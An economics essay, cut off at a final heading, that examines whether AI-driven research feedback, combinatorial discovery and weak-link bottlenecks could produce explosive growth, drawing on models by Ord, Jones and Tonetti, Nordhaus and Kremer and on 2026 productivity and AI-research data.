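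A century of progress in a decade would require research effort to grow only about 2.2-fold a year. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips could support about 10 million virtual researchers in early 2026, roughly the number of human researchers, if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain. The capacity of these chips has doubled about every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Chips alone would provide about enough growth in research effort, but only if this pace lasted for ten years, which would raise capacity about 4,000-fold.

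The calculation is most doubtful where research depends on physical experiments, since ten million times as many researchers can't make a clinical trial finish ten million times sooner. The paper includes an alternative suggested by Trammell, in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort raises growth from 1.5 percent to about 20 percent by the end of the decade. Since growth averages about half that over the ten years, the decade brings roughly 70 years of progress. This version also leaves out the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and including it would reduce the figure further.

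If the 10 percent annual growth in Charles Jones's thought experiment came entirely from productivity, research effort would have to grow by 32 percent a year, with the same λ and β. That is eight times the baseline rate but far below the growth in the conservative scenario.

### How long each round takes

The feedback equation assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test an AI system before the system can help to build its successor. Ord calls the time for one round of the loop the generation time. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the improvement it brings. His theorem states that A has a finite-time singularity exactly when two conditions hold:

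- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite
- the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Each round adds only a finite amount, so A can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds finish before that date. That requires the first sum to be finite. The second condition ensures that the improvements raise A past every level instead of adding up to a fixed limit.

Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers run on the chips they design, and they take two years to double the chips' speed. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings take four years in total, so speed reaches infinity after four years. But if any step in each doubling, such as equipping a factory, always takes at least a month, the total time is infinite and there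 is no singularity.

Rounds that shrink towards zero may still shrink too slowly to produce a singularity. Ord compares two loops to show that the size of the improvements matters little. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A becomes 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after four rounds and just over two years it is about 10^620. This loop has no singularity, because its total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, is infinite. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. After 60 years A has risen by less than 100, but it reaches infinity shortly before year 101.

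Growth can still be faster than exponential with a minimum generation time, because each round can bring a larger percentage improvement than the last. In the explosive case from the first table, with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, the singularity in year 5.8 disappears if improvements take effect only once every six months. Efficiency rises 74-fold after five years instead of 3,100-fold, but about 500-million-fold after ten. The improvement per round climbs from 35 percent in the first round to more than 2,000 percent in the twentieth.

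Doubling times in this example shrink towards zero even though every round takes six months, so they are a poor guide to the length of a round. Ord recommends that AI companies report their generation times, because these indicate how much faster the loop could still become.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the development cycle limits how strongly progress can feed on itself once research is fast. The paper compares the strength of feedback with the rate at which research gets harder, much as the ratio λ/β does. It adds that laboratories that share improvements can together pass the threshold for self-amplifying progress even if none could alone. Measurements within a single company could therefore miss an acceleration across the field.

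### When researchers and combinations both multiply

In combinatorial search, growth can explode with a fixed number of researchers, because each discovery gives them more combinations to try. The feedback model does not include combinations; instead, each discovery adds researchers. In Jones's analogy of research as fishing in a pond, new combinations add fish, while automated research adds fishermen. Aghion and colleagues note that AI might solve a problem with the fishermen without changing what is in the pond.

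If both mechanisms operate, their effects on the exponent add up. In the search model, a θ that falls at close to the critical rate gives an equation in which the exponent on A is φ + m, apart from a logarithm, where m measures how well search keeps up with the growing number of combinations. If the number of researchers also rises in proportion to A, the exponent becomes φ + m + λ. With φ = 0.5, m = 0.25 and λ = 0.4, search alone gives 0.75 and the feedback from researchers alone gives 0.9. Neither is explosive, but together they give 1.15, which implies a singularity. (This treats the knowledge stock and the efficiency of AI as one quantity. If general knowledge improves AI less than proportionally, the feedback adds less than λ.)

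Each mechanism also weakens the main obstacle to the other. AI researchers could lower the cost of developing ideas, which limits growth in Weitzman's model. In the feedback model, the obstacle is that ideas get harder to find. Drawing on the search model of Agrawal and colleagues, Trammell and Korinek suggest that this is partly because the human brain can't consider large combinations of ideas. Large AI models might therefore face a lower β than people do, and their research could lead to explosive growth where that of a human workforce with the same λ would not.

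A fixed θ above zero produces a singularity even with a constant number of researchers, so adding researchers only makes it happen sooner. In the search model with φ = 1, a starting x of 0.01 and 2 percent initial growth, the singularity takes 232 years to arrive if the number of researchers is fixed. It takes just under 50 years if that number rises in proportion to A, without duplication. Almost all of the reduction comes from the extra researchers, and the combinations noticeably speed up growth only in the last year or so.

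## How bottlenecks slow an acceleration

Growth explodes most easily in models where machines do all of production or all of research. While people still do part of the work, that part can hold back the rest. Economists first studied this problem in the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many musicians and minutes to play a Beethoven piece as it did two hundred years ago. Factories have become many times more productive since then, and musicians' pay has had to keep up with factory pay, so a concert now costs far more relative to a shirt. William Baumol described this pattern, called cost disease, in the 1960s. It can slow a whole economy if people spend a growing share of their income on whatever improves least.

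### Cost disease and the tests for a singularity

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2021) asks whether progress this fast in one part of the economy will speed up the rest or whether cost disease will hold it back.

In a 2017 draft, Nordhaus imagines an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. If productivity grows by 10 percent a year in information and 1 percent in handicrafts, and people start by spending half their income on each, consumption grows by 5.5 percent a year at first. Later growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which purchases of information rise relative to purchases of handicrafts when the relative price of information falls by 1 percent.

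At an elasticity of 0.5, people buy more information every year but spend a smaller share of their income on it, because its price falls faster than their purchases rise. After 50 years the share is down to about 10 percent and consumption grows by only 1.9 percent a year. At an elasticity of 2, information takes up 99 percent of spending by then, and growth is close to 10 percent. Nordhaus calls this outcome "growth euphoria", but even then consumption can't grow faster than the fastest sector. Growth without limit requires information to replace labour and materials in *production*, again with an elasticity above 1.

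American consumers behave more like the economy with cost disease. Nordhaus compared 89 categories of spending between 1929 and 2012 and found that categories whose prices fell faster tended to shrink as a share of people's budgets.

On the production side, Nordhaus proposed signs that should appear in the data as a singularity approaches. A forum summary, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists the results of six tests. Productivity and wage growth should accelerate, but both were slowing. Capital should become very cheap and grow relative to output, but apart from computers its price was falling slowly, and the stock was shrinking relative to output. Capital's share of income and the share of information equipment in the capital stock were both rising, as the theory predicts, but so slowly that transforming the economy would take a century or more. He concluded that the singularity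 was not near, and that the tests could give early warning if it came closer.

One of the tests may look for a change in the wrong direction. If cheap AI workers made each dollar of capital more productive, as Erdil and Besiroglu expect, capital would fall relative to output. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which updates Nordhaus's work every month, leaves out that test because its direction is ambiguous. It follows 12 indicators, including three of Nordhaus's. In July 2026 it rated six as neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. Growth in output and productivity was among the neutral ones. The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. Both had been rising for a long time, and the tracker deliberately counts the persistence of an old trend as evidence,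 so neither rating shows a recent change.

### The arithmetic of weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart because rubber seals, called O-rings, had turned brittle in the cold. The quality of its other parts made no difference. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993, and a task that can hold back the whole process is now called a weak link. Charles Jones (2026) applies the theory to AI in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. He concludes that because damage to one weak link can ruin the whole system, a criminal with a powerful AI could do great harm, for example by hacking the financial system, well before most of the economic benefits arrive.

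To see how much a weak link matters, suppose that output Y depends on two groups of tasks, X and Z, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. Then

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

where a and b are constants. In a competitive market, the share of spending that goes to X, written s, equals a/X as a fraction of the right-hand side. Now let X become free and unlimited. Its term drops to zero, the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − s of its old value, and output rises by the factor

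1/(1 − s)

The same arithmetic applies to a 100-minute journey that includes a two-minute ferry crossing. If the ferry were infinitely fast, the journey would still take 98 minutes.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) use this result in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* to estimate how much AI could add to output. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so free and unlimited software would raise output by about 2 percent. Assuming cognitive work earns a third of GDP, having AI do all of it would raise output by 50 percent. Doubling the productivity of cognitive work would raise output by 20 percent and a tenfold improvement would raise it by 43 percent, so further improvement would add little.

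For other elasticities σ below 1, the factor becomes (1/(1 − s)) to the power σ/(1 − σ). It is very sensitive to σ:

| Share of spending that becomes free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.2 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

At σ = 1, making even one task free would raise output without limit.

Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they argue that σ must be lower still, because those estimates also capture firms switching tasks from people to machines. They also note that a chip holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that goes to computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3 percent. With an elasticity above 1, that share should have grown. Conversable Economist's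 *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) suggests that few people in 1970, if told that computing was about to become 100 million times cheaper, would have guessed that American growth would stay at 2 percent.

The formula probably understates the long-run gain, though, because it holds the output of all other tasks fixed. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who do it now could move to the remaining tasks. If they and their equipment were as productive there as those already in place, output would rise by 125 percent instead of 50 with σ = 0.5. An accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician, so the lower figure is a better guide to the first few years than to the first few decades.

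### Simulating seventy years of automation forwards

These calculations assume that a fixed set of tasks becomes free all at once. In Jones and Tonetti's full model, automation spreads gradually, as firms use either people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. A firm that replaces a welder with a robot when the two cost the same saves nothing that year. The savings come later, because robots improve faster than welders. If they improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster, the robot does the job for about 30 percent less than the welder after ten years.

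The figure of 3.6 points is Jones and Tonetti's estimate for American business since 1950. The estimate depends on how much work machines had taken over, so they asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks that people did in 1950 and to judge when machines took over each one. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. If machines had taken over no more tasks since 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, even with machines improving as fast as they did.

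Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and their estimate depends heavily on it. Halving ChatGPT's figure for the speed of automation lowers the estimated lead of machines over people from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1.

The simulations of the future include research, which uses a constant share of output and makes machines better. Automation raises output, which funds more research and leads to more automation. The simulations assume that ideas get harder to find at the rate Jones infers from American data (φ = −2). The January 2026 draft, which Agrawal and colleagues cite in *AI in Science*, put income per person 4 percent above its old trend after 20 years and 19 percent above it after 40. In the figures Jones presented in May, the gains are 4 percent after 20 years, 15 percent after 40 and 38 percent after 60. Growth rises only from 2 to 2.6 percent over the first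 40 years.

In the fastest scenario, "Moore's Law everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.7 percent and reaches 7.3 percent after ten years and 13 percent after twenty. Income is about three times its old trend after twenty years and more than twenty times after thirty. In the March draft, which has slightly slower growth, income becomes infinite about 40 years after the start unless some essential tasks always need people.

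The simulation starts in 2020 and has growth jump to 4.7 percent that year, which did not happen. The scenario is so easier to defend as a description of what would follow if machines everywhere began to improve that fast than as a forecast for 2040.

### How fast will the remaining tasks go?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between the two groups' forecasts to weak links. The groups disagree mostly about how long these links will last. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts much of Jones and Tonetti's reasoning but predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Jones and Tonetti list work that people will probably still do for decades, such as running a kindergarten class, rewiring a renovated building or comforting a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose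 robots by about 2030, and so expects AI to outperform people by then at whichever of these tasks growth requires. The remaining weak links would then be inputs such as energy rather than human labour, so the elasticity would no longer matter much.

The two sides assume very different speeds of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's main case, machines initially take on 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and in the computer case 4 percent. If the rate stayed constant, reducing the human share of tasks from 19 percent to 1 percent would take about 170 years at 1.7 percent and 74 years at 4 percent. The waits are shorter in the simulations because the rate rises over time. To make the same reduction in ten years, machines would have to take on a quarter of the remaining tasks every year.

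Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned in one task to others, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 could hardly show the effect. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from trends since 1950. But the main evidence for it is AI's success at cognitive tasks, which doesn't show how fast firms will put robots to work in kindergartens and on building sites. Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which was still spreading in 2026, more than 20 years after driverless cars completed a desert race run by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

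An economy can also get around a bottleneck without automating it. Coey (2025) quotes Baumol on the mass media, which created close substitutes for live performance and raised productivity "spectacularly". A quartet still needs four players, but its recording can reach a million listeners. How far such substitution can go depends on how many people insist on the original.

Jones and Tonetti define tasks broadly enough to allow for some of this. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and later with a satellite-guided tractor, and the model counts each new method as progress on the same task. A recording could likewise count as a new way to entertain listeners, so what looks like a way around a weak link would appear in the model as faster automation. But this works only if people regard the recording as the same product. Jones and Tonetti also tried a version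 in which entirely new goods bring new tasks, and report that many of its predictions were similar.

### Bottlenecks in the laboratory

Research also has weak links. In a 2023 model of prioritized search, Agrawal and colleagues describe a laboratory that uses predictions to decide which candidates to test first. Because testing is costly, better predictions help the laboratory by letting it test promising candidates sooner.

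Suppose that 1 percent of a very long list of molecules work, and that the laboratory can test five a year. If it picks at random, it finds a working molecule once every 20 years on average. With perfect predictions, all five tests succeed. Further improvements in AI can't help after that, because each test can find at most one working molecule. But each additional test now yields a hundred times as many discoveries as before, so doubling the laboratory's capacity would bring five more a year instead of one more every 20 years. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that much of the potential gain from AI may be lost unless laboratories also invest in testing.

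Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a more general model. (He and Charles Jones are different economists who have written about AI together.) He divides research into many necessary tasks and asks how much progress a fixed budget can buy. That depends on the share of tasks that AI and other machines can do, how productive they are at those tasks, and how easily one task can substitute for another.

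The table applies his formula with an elasticity of one half. It starts from a laboratory where machines do their tasks no more cheaply than people would, and shows how many times faster research becomes as they improve:

| Share of tasks machines can do | Machines 4 times as productive | 100 times | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 28 | 100 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 84 | 10,000 |
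| 100% | 4 | 100 | No limit |

When machines can do half the tasks, a hundredfold improvement in the machines makes research only 3.3 times as fast. Even this gain requires the laboratory to spend less on the tasks that have become cheap and hire more people for the others. The share of tasks machines can do matters more than anything else when the machines improve a great deal, but raising it above half hardly matters when they improve only a little.

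For small improvements, Benjamin Jones derives a rule that a laboratory can check against its accounts. The percentage speedup in research equals the percentage improvement in machines multiplied by the machines' share of the budget. If a laboratory spends 20 percent of its budget on machines, a 10 percent improvement in them speeds up research by about 2 percent. As machines get better, their share of the budget shrinks, and so does the benefit of the next improvement. In the first row of the table, the share falls from 50 percent to 9 percent after the hundredfold improvement.

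The four-stage model in *AI in Science* multiplies its stages together, so a hundredfold improvement at any one stage makes research a hundred times faster. (The success rate of designs can't exceed 100 percent, but every gain up to that limit counts in full.) In Benjamin Jones's model, a hundredfold improvement has that effect only in the last row, where machines do everything. The multiplying model therefore gives AI at a single stage the effect it should have only if it took over the whole of research. This may matter little for small improvements in a stage that takes up most of the cost, but the model becomes steadily less reliable as AI pulls ahead of the other stages.

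Slow research also adds to the delays caused by bottlenecks in production. A drug discovered in half the time still needs approval, factories and doctors before it raises incomes or extends lives.

### When the last weak links disappear

The formula 1/(1 − s) implies that the largest gains in output come last. With an elasticity of one half, making half of all tasks free doubles output. Making half of the remaining tasks free doubles output again, and so does cutting the remaining tasks from 2 percent of the total to 1 percent. An economy could therefore automate most of its work, see modest gains, and still have nearly all of its growth ahead.

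Jones and Tonetti simulate three endings. If 3 percent of tasks always need people, growth speeds up for a long time but finally sinks to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume that people get better at their work. If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes. In their main case, the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and the outcome depends on a single number, Φ, which combines all the feedback from output to research to better machines and back to output. When Φ is below 1, the economy has a steady state in which income per person grows at

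Φn/(1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. When Φ is above 1, growth explodes.

With data for American business as a whole, Φ is 0.95 in the March draft. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, steady-state growth is 19 percent. Yet growth is still only about 2.5 percent after 40 years, because an economy so close to the threshold approaches its steady state extremely slowly. A comparison of steady states alone would show automation raising growth from 2 to 19 percent, which is correct in the model but no guide to growth in the lifetime of anyone now alive. Such a comparison hides a long delay here, whereas in other models it hides a large acceleration.

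In the January draft, only two months earlier, Jones and Tonetti put the feedback above the threshold, and the same model led to an explosion. The revision gave the economy a steady state instead, but lowered the predicted gain after 40 years only from 19 to 13 percent. The paths to the three endings are also almost indistinguishable for the first 75 years. Modest growth over the next few decades would therefore be poor evidence about which ending lies ahead.

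Nordhaus's tests might not show whether growth is exploding either. With data from the computer industry, Φ is about 2 and growth explodes, but in the main case capital's share of income stays near 36 percent because human work becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. Waiting for that share to approach 100 percent would therefore mean missing the explosion.

Weak links therefore cap output while people still do essential tasks, and they delay the acceleration for as long as those tasks are slow to automate. They permanently prevent an explosion only if some essential tasks can never be automated, or if the weak links reduce the feedback enough to keep Φ below 1. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation of research, bottlenecks likewise do not prevent a singularity as long as automation spreads to new tasks fast enough.

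## What the growth record and the first years of AI research show

Two economies can both grow at 2 percent a year while one is on a steady path and the other is heading for explosive growth. They differ in how growth responds as knowledge accumulates. To tell them apart, an economist needs growth rates and researcher counts over a period long enough to show a trend.

That period may be very long. Suppose quarterly growth typically differs from its true average by 3 percentage points, with independent errors from quarter to quarter. The average over n quarters is then typically off by about 3/√n points. If a change stands out once it is twice this error, a jump from 2 to 4 percent would stand out after nine quarters. A rise from 2 to 2.07 percent, which may be all that a small θ produces in its first century, would take about 1,800 years to stand out.

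### A century and a half near 2 percent

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1870. Total output has grown faster because the population has grown too. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) puts average GDP growth since 1947 at 3.1 percent a year, so a year of 3 percent growth is ordinary.

Charles Jones points out, in an article that Conversable Economist discusses, that income growth stayed near 2 percent even though better instruments and equipment automated some of the work of finding ideas. Conversable Economist suggests that the economy may have needed the period's extraordinary run of inventions just to keep growing at that rate.

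If so, growth has been steady because better tools happened to raise it about as much as harder problems lowered it, and that balance may not last. Jones himself considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, despite the record.

### More researchers for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two co-authors, measures the decline in research productivity. It divides the growth rate of an outcome, such as crop yields or total factor productivity, by the number of researchers working on it. It counts researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly educated worker, so spending on equipment is included.

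Research effort in the American economy as a whole rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2010s, while productivity growth roughly halved. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5 percent a year. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years, but by 2014 each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Bloom and his co-authors also found declines in agriculture and medicine.

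The studies of single products address an objection to the economy-wide figure. If researchers spread out over more products, growth per researcher falls even when no product gets harder to improve. This spreading out can't explain the decline for chips or maize, since each is a single product.

Percentage growth per researcher can fall even while each researcher achieves more, and chips are an extreme example. Doubling the transistor count of a 1971 chip added about 2,300 transistors, while doubling that of a chip with 2 billion adds 2 billion. The later doubling takes about 18 times as many researchers, so each one adds almost 50,000 times as many transistors as before but a much smaller percentage.

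The decline is strong evidence that human researchers, with the tools they had, were not on a path to explosive growth. If θ had been large enough to matter, a 23-fold increase in effort should have raised growth enormously. The decline is weaker evidence about what happens when the tools change, because the estimated φ summarises how people searched in the past.

### Acceleration over thousands of years

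Growth looks less steady over a longer record. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* compares its simulation of paired ideas with a chart of GDP per person over two thousand years, and both stay nearly flat before rising sharply. They differ only in the last hundred years, when growth in GDP per person was constant.

Michael Kremer, who also devised the O-ring theory, explained the acceleration without any combinations in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He assumed that every person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everybody can use the result. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to the population, p. He also assumed that before modern times better technology led to more people rather than richer people, so population grew in step with technology. Together these assumptions give

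dp/dt = k·p²

where k is a constant. This is the pairs equation with people in place of ideas. Its solution is a hyperbola, which has a finite-time singularity.

Kremer tested whether population growth speeds up as population rises, using estimates of world population going back a million years. The growth rate did rise roughly in line with population. For example, the population grew by about half a percent a year when it was 1 billion, in the early 1800s, and by nearly 2 percent a year when it was 3 billion, around 1960.

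He also used a natural experiment. When the last ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island north of Tasmania. The larger regions could support more people and so more inventors. When Europeans reconnected the regions after 1500, the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology was, and the people of Flinders Island had long since died out. Five regions would fall in this exact order by chance once in 120 times. But the regions also differed in climate and in the plants and animals that people could domesticate.

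The population data are the weakest part of the case. For most of the million years they are educated guesses from scattered archaeological finds, and historians often fill the gaps by assuming smooth growth. Very slow growth until about 1700, followed by a single speed-up, could produce much the same data points as hyperbolic growth, but only hyperbolic growth would give a reason to expect another speed-up.

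Kremer's relationship also no longer holds. With more than 8 billion people, it implies population growth of over 4 percent a year, but actual growth is below 1 percent. Kremer allowed for this by letting birth rates fall as people grow rich.

The long-run growth record is of little use for estimating θ, even if the data are right. Kremer's mechanism and the combinatorial model of Koppl and colleagues both produce a long flat stretch followed by a takeoff. They differ once the number of inventors stops growing, when the growth rate would be constant under Kremer's equation but keep rising in the combinatorial model. We can't check which is right because there has been no long period of modern research with a constant research workforce.

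### How often inventions reuse known parts

If combinations drive discovery, new inventions should consist mostly of known parts in new arrangements. Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas (2013) studied this using the technology classes that the American patent office assigns. They treated a patent as a new combination if its classes had not appeared together before.

The share of such patents depends heavily on how finely one divides technology into classes. About 450 broad classes form 101,025 pairs, and millions of patents can use up most of them. The patent office's 150,000 subclasses form more than 11 billion pairs, nearly a thousand times the number of patents the United States has ever granted, so almost any patent could look like a new combination.

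The drug data that Teng uses avoid this problem because chemistry defines the parts. The 13,786 drugs come from 310 firms and contain 1,044 different functional groups. A drug counts as a combination if all its groups are known but the firm that developed it has never used them together. For example, a firm that joins two groups from its own antihistamine with one from a competitor's has made a combination.

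Between 1990 and 2010, combinations rose from 68 to 82 percent of new drugs, while drugs with a new group fell from 20 to 8 percent. The total number of new drugs stayed at roughly 650 a year, whereas the patent counts that Jones uses to argue for thin tails rose. Here too the result depends on the definition, since the average share of combinations drops from 79 to 65 percent if a combination has to be new to the whole market instead of just to the firm.

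These figures show that recombination is common, but not that the growing number of combinations speeds up discovery. The 1,044 groups allow about 10 trillion sets of five, the typical number in a drug. Chemists therefore had far more combinations than they could use, and adding to them did not raise the yearly total. (The study does not hold research spending constant, so spending may have changed too.)

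Teng also compares firms, and this comparison comes closest to θ. A firm that knew 1 percent more functional groups at the start of a five-year period patented 1.07 percent more drugs during it. In the search model, if a researcher or firm can use 1 percent more ideas, discoveries rise by

x/(1 − e^(−x)) percent

where x is θ times the number of usable ideas times ln 2. At θ = 0 this is exactly 1. An estimate of 1.07 corresponds to an x of about 0.14, or a θ of 0.002 for a firm that knows 100 groups. Given the statistical uncertainty, θ could be anywhere from zero to about 0.006.

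This isn't a proper estimate of θ, because firms that know more chemistry probably also employ more chemists. When Teng controls for firm size, measured by earlier drugs, the figure falls to 0.88, though it could easily be 0.5 or 1.3. Still, the result suggests that before modern AI, discoveries in this field rose roughly in proportion to known ingredients, as the model predicts when θ is close to zero.

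### Faster discovery with AI

AI has since solved problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a study by Federal Reserve staff, cites the solution of the Navier-Stokes problem on the motion of fluids as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

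Mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a computer can check a formal proof quickly and cheaply. This almost eliminates the cost of testing, which limits growth in Weitzman's model.

AI research also seems to have sped up. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

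The break may have a more ordinary cause than AI improving itself. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had trouble enlarging its training runs for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the rapid fall in loss would end once OpenAI had caught up. A few months of data after the break aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that loss leaves out the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

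METR has also studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) treats the result as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, and as moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

On an index that combines many tests of AI ability, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, notes that each company sped up once, at a different time. This looks more like one improvement in training methods reaching two companies than like a self-reinforcing process, which should speed up the same company repeatedly.

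Anthropic estimated in September 2026, using ratings from its own models, that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Even if 26 percent of research became free, the weak-link formula with an elasticity of one half implies that research would speed up by only 35 percent, as long as the remaining work stayed the same. The rapid rise in the share may therefore matter more than its level.

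### From written code to finished software

Programming shows how much of a gain can disappear before a product is finished. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who started using AI tools with similar developers and compared the two groups before and after the tools were adopted.

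Three generations of tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by a cumulative 40, 140 and 180 percent. But Demirer and colleagues found that the 180 percent increase in commits came with increases of only 50 percent in the number of projects and 30 percent in releases that users can install. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use did not rise.

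Demirer and colleagues put the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the whole economy. At that value, 180 percent more coding would raise output by 30 percent if coding initially made up about 57 percent of the cost and everything else stayed the same. Unlimited coding would then raise output by only 33 percent, so nearly all of the possible gain would already have arrived. (This calculation applies the elasticity to coding and the other work on a release, which is not exactly what they estimated.)

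The results support the idea of weak links, at least for now. They don't show how long these weak links will last, since AI could also take over testing, design and the decision about what to build. Releases are an imperfect measure, because one release can contain far more than another.

### Output and productivity in 2026

Quarterly growth varies so much that one fast quarter is almost no evidence about the trend. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026), up from the first estimate of 3.4 percent a month earlier. Growth in the second quarter was 2.2 percent. A chart in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) shows quarterly rates of 0.1, 4 and 0.2 percent at different points in 2025.

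Part of the growth also comes from building AI rather than using it. Data centres count towards GDP when companies build them, whether or not they make anybody more productive. Econbrowser notes that AI investment contributed substantially to growth in the third quarter, but that imports of equipment offset much of this.

Output per hour worked is more informative. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives the following growth rates for American business outside farming:

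| Period | Growth in output per hour, a year |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.9% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| Since 1947 | 2.2% |

Productivity growth has recovered from the slow 2010s, but only to its long-run average. Manufacturing productivity has grown by 0.3 percent a year since 2019. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the recovery began before generative AI spread, and that AI has had little effect on total productivity so far, but they expect the effect to become large and lasting.

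Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The drop continues the long rise in capital's share that the Stanford tracker records, so it is weak evidence of a new trend.

### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting events) about American growth. Participants forecast growth overall and under a "rapid" scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, autonomous AI researchers do in months or days what used to take years. Economists gave the scenario a 14 percent chance.

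The median forecasts for annual GDP growth in the five years before 2050 were:

| Group | Overall | If AI progress is rapid | Typical range if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |

The range runs from the typical 10th-percentile forecast of growth to the typical 90th-percentile forecast. Karger and colleagues found that economists mostly justified their caution by pointing to the decades it took for electricity and computers to raise productivity. The economists also mentioned an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips.

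In the rapid scenario, economists forecast GDP growth below the 4 percent that Agrawal and colleagues call transformational. The economists expect growth in total factor productivity to more than double, from about 1 percent now to 2.5 percent by 2050. They do not expect GDP growth to double, partly because they expect fewer people to work.

People who work on AI often predict much faster growth. Moll and Imas cite predictions of 10 to 15 percent a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and 30 percent or more from the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to plan for an economy that doubles repeatedly in the 2030s.

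Karger and colleagues found that these differences came mainly from disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy, more than about how fast AI will improve. Better forecasts of AI's abilities would therefore leave most of the dispute unresolved.

### What a rising θ would look like

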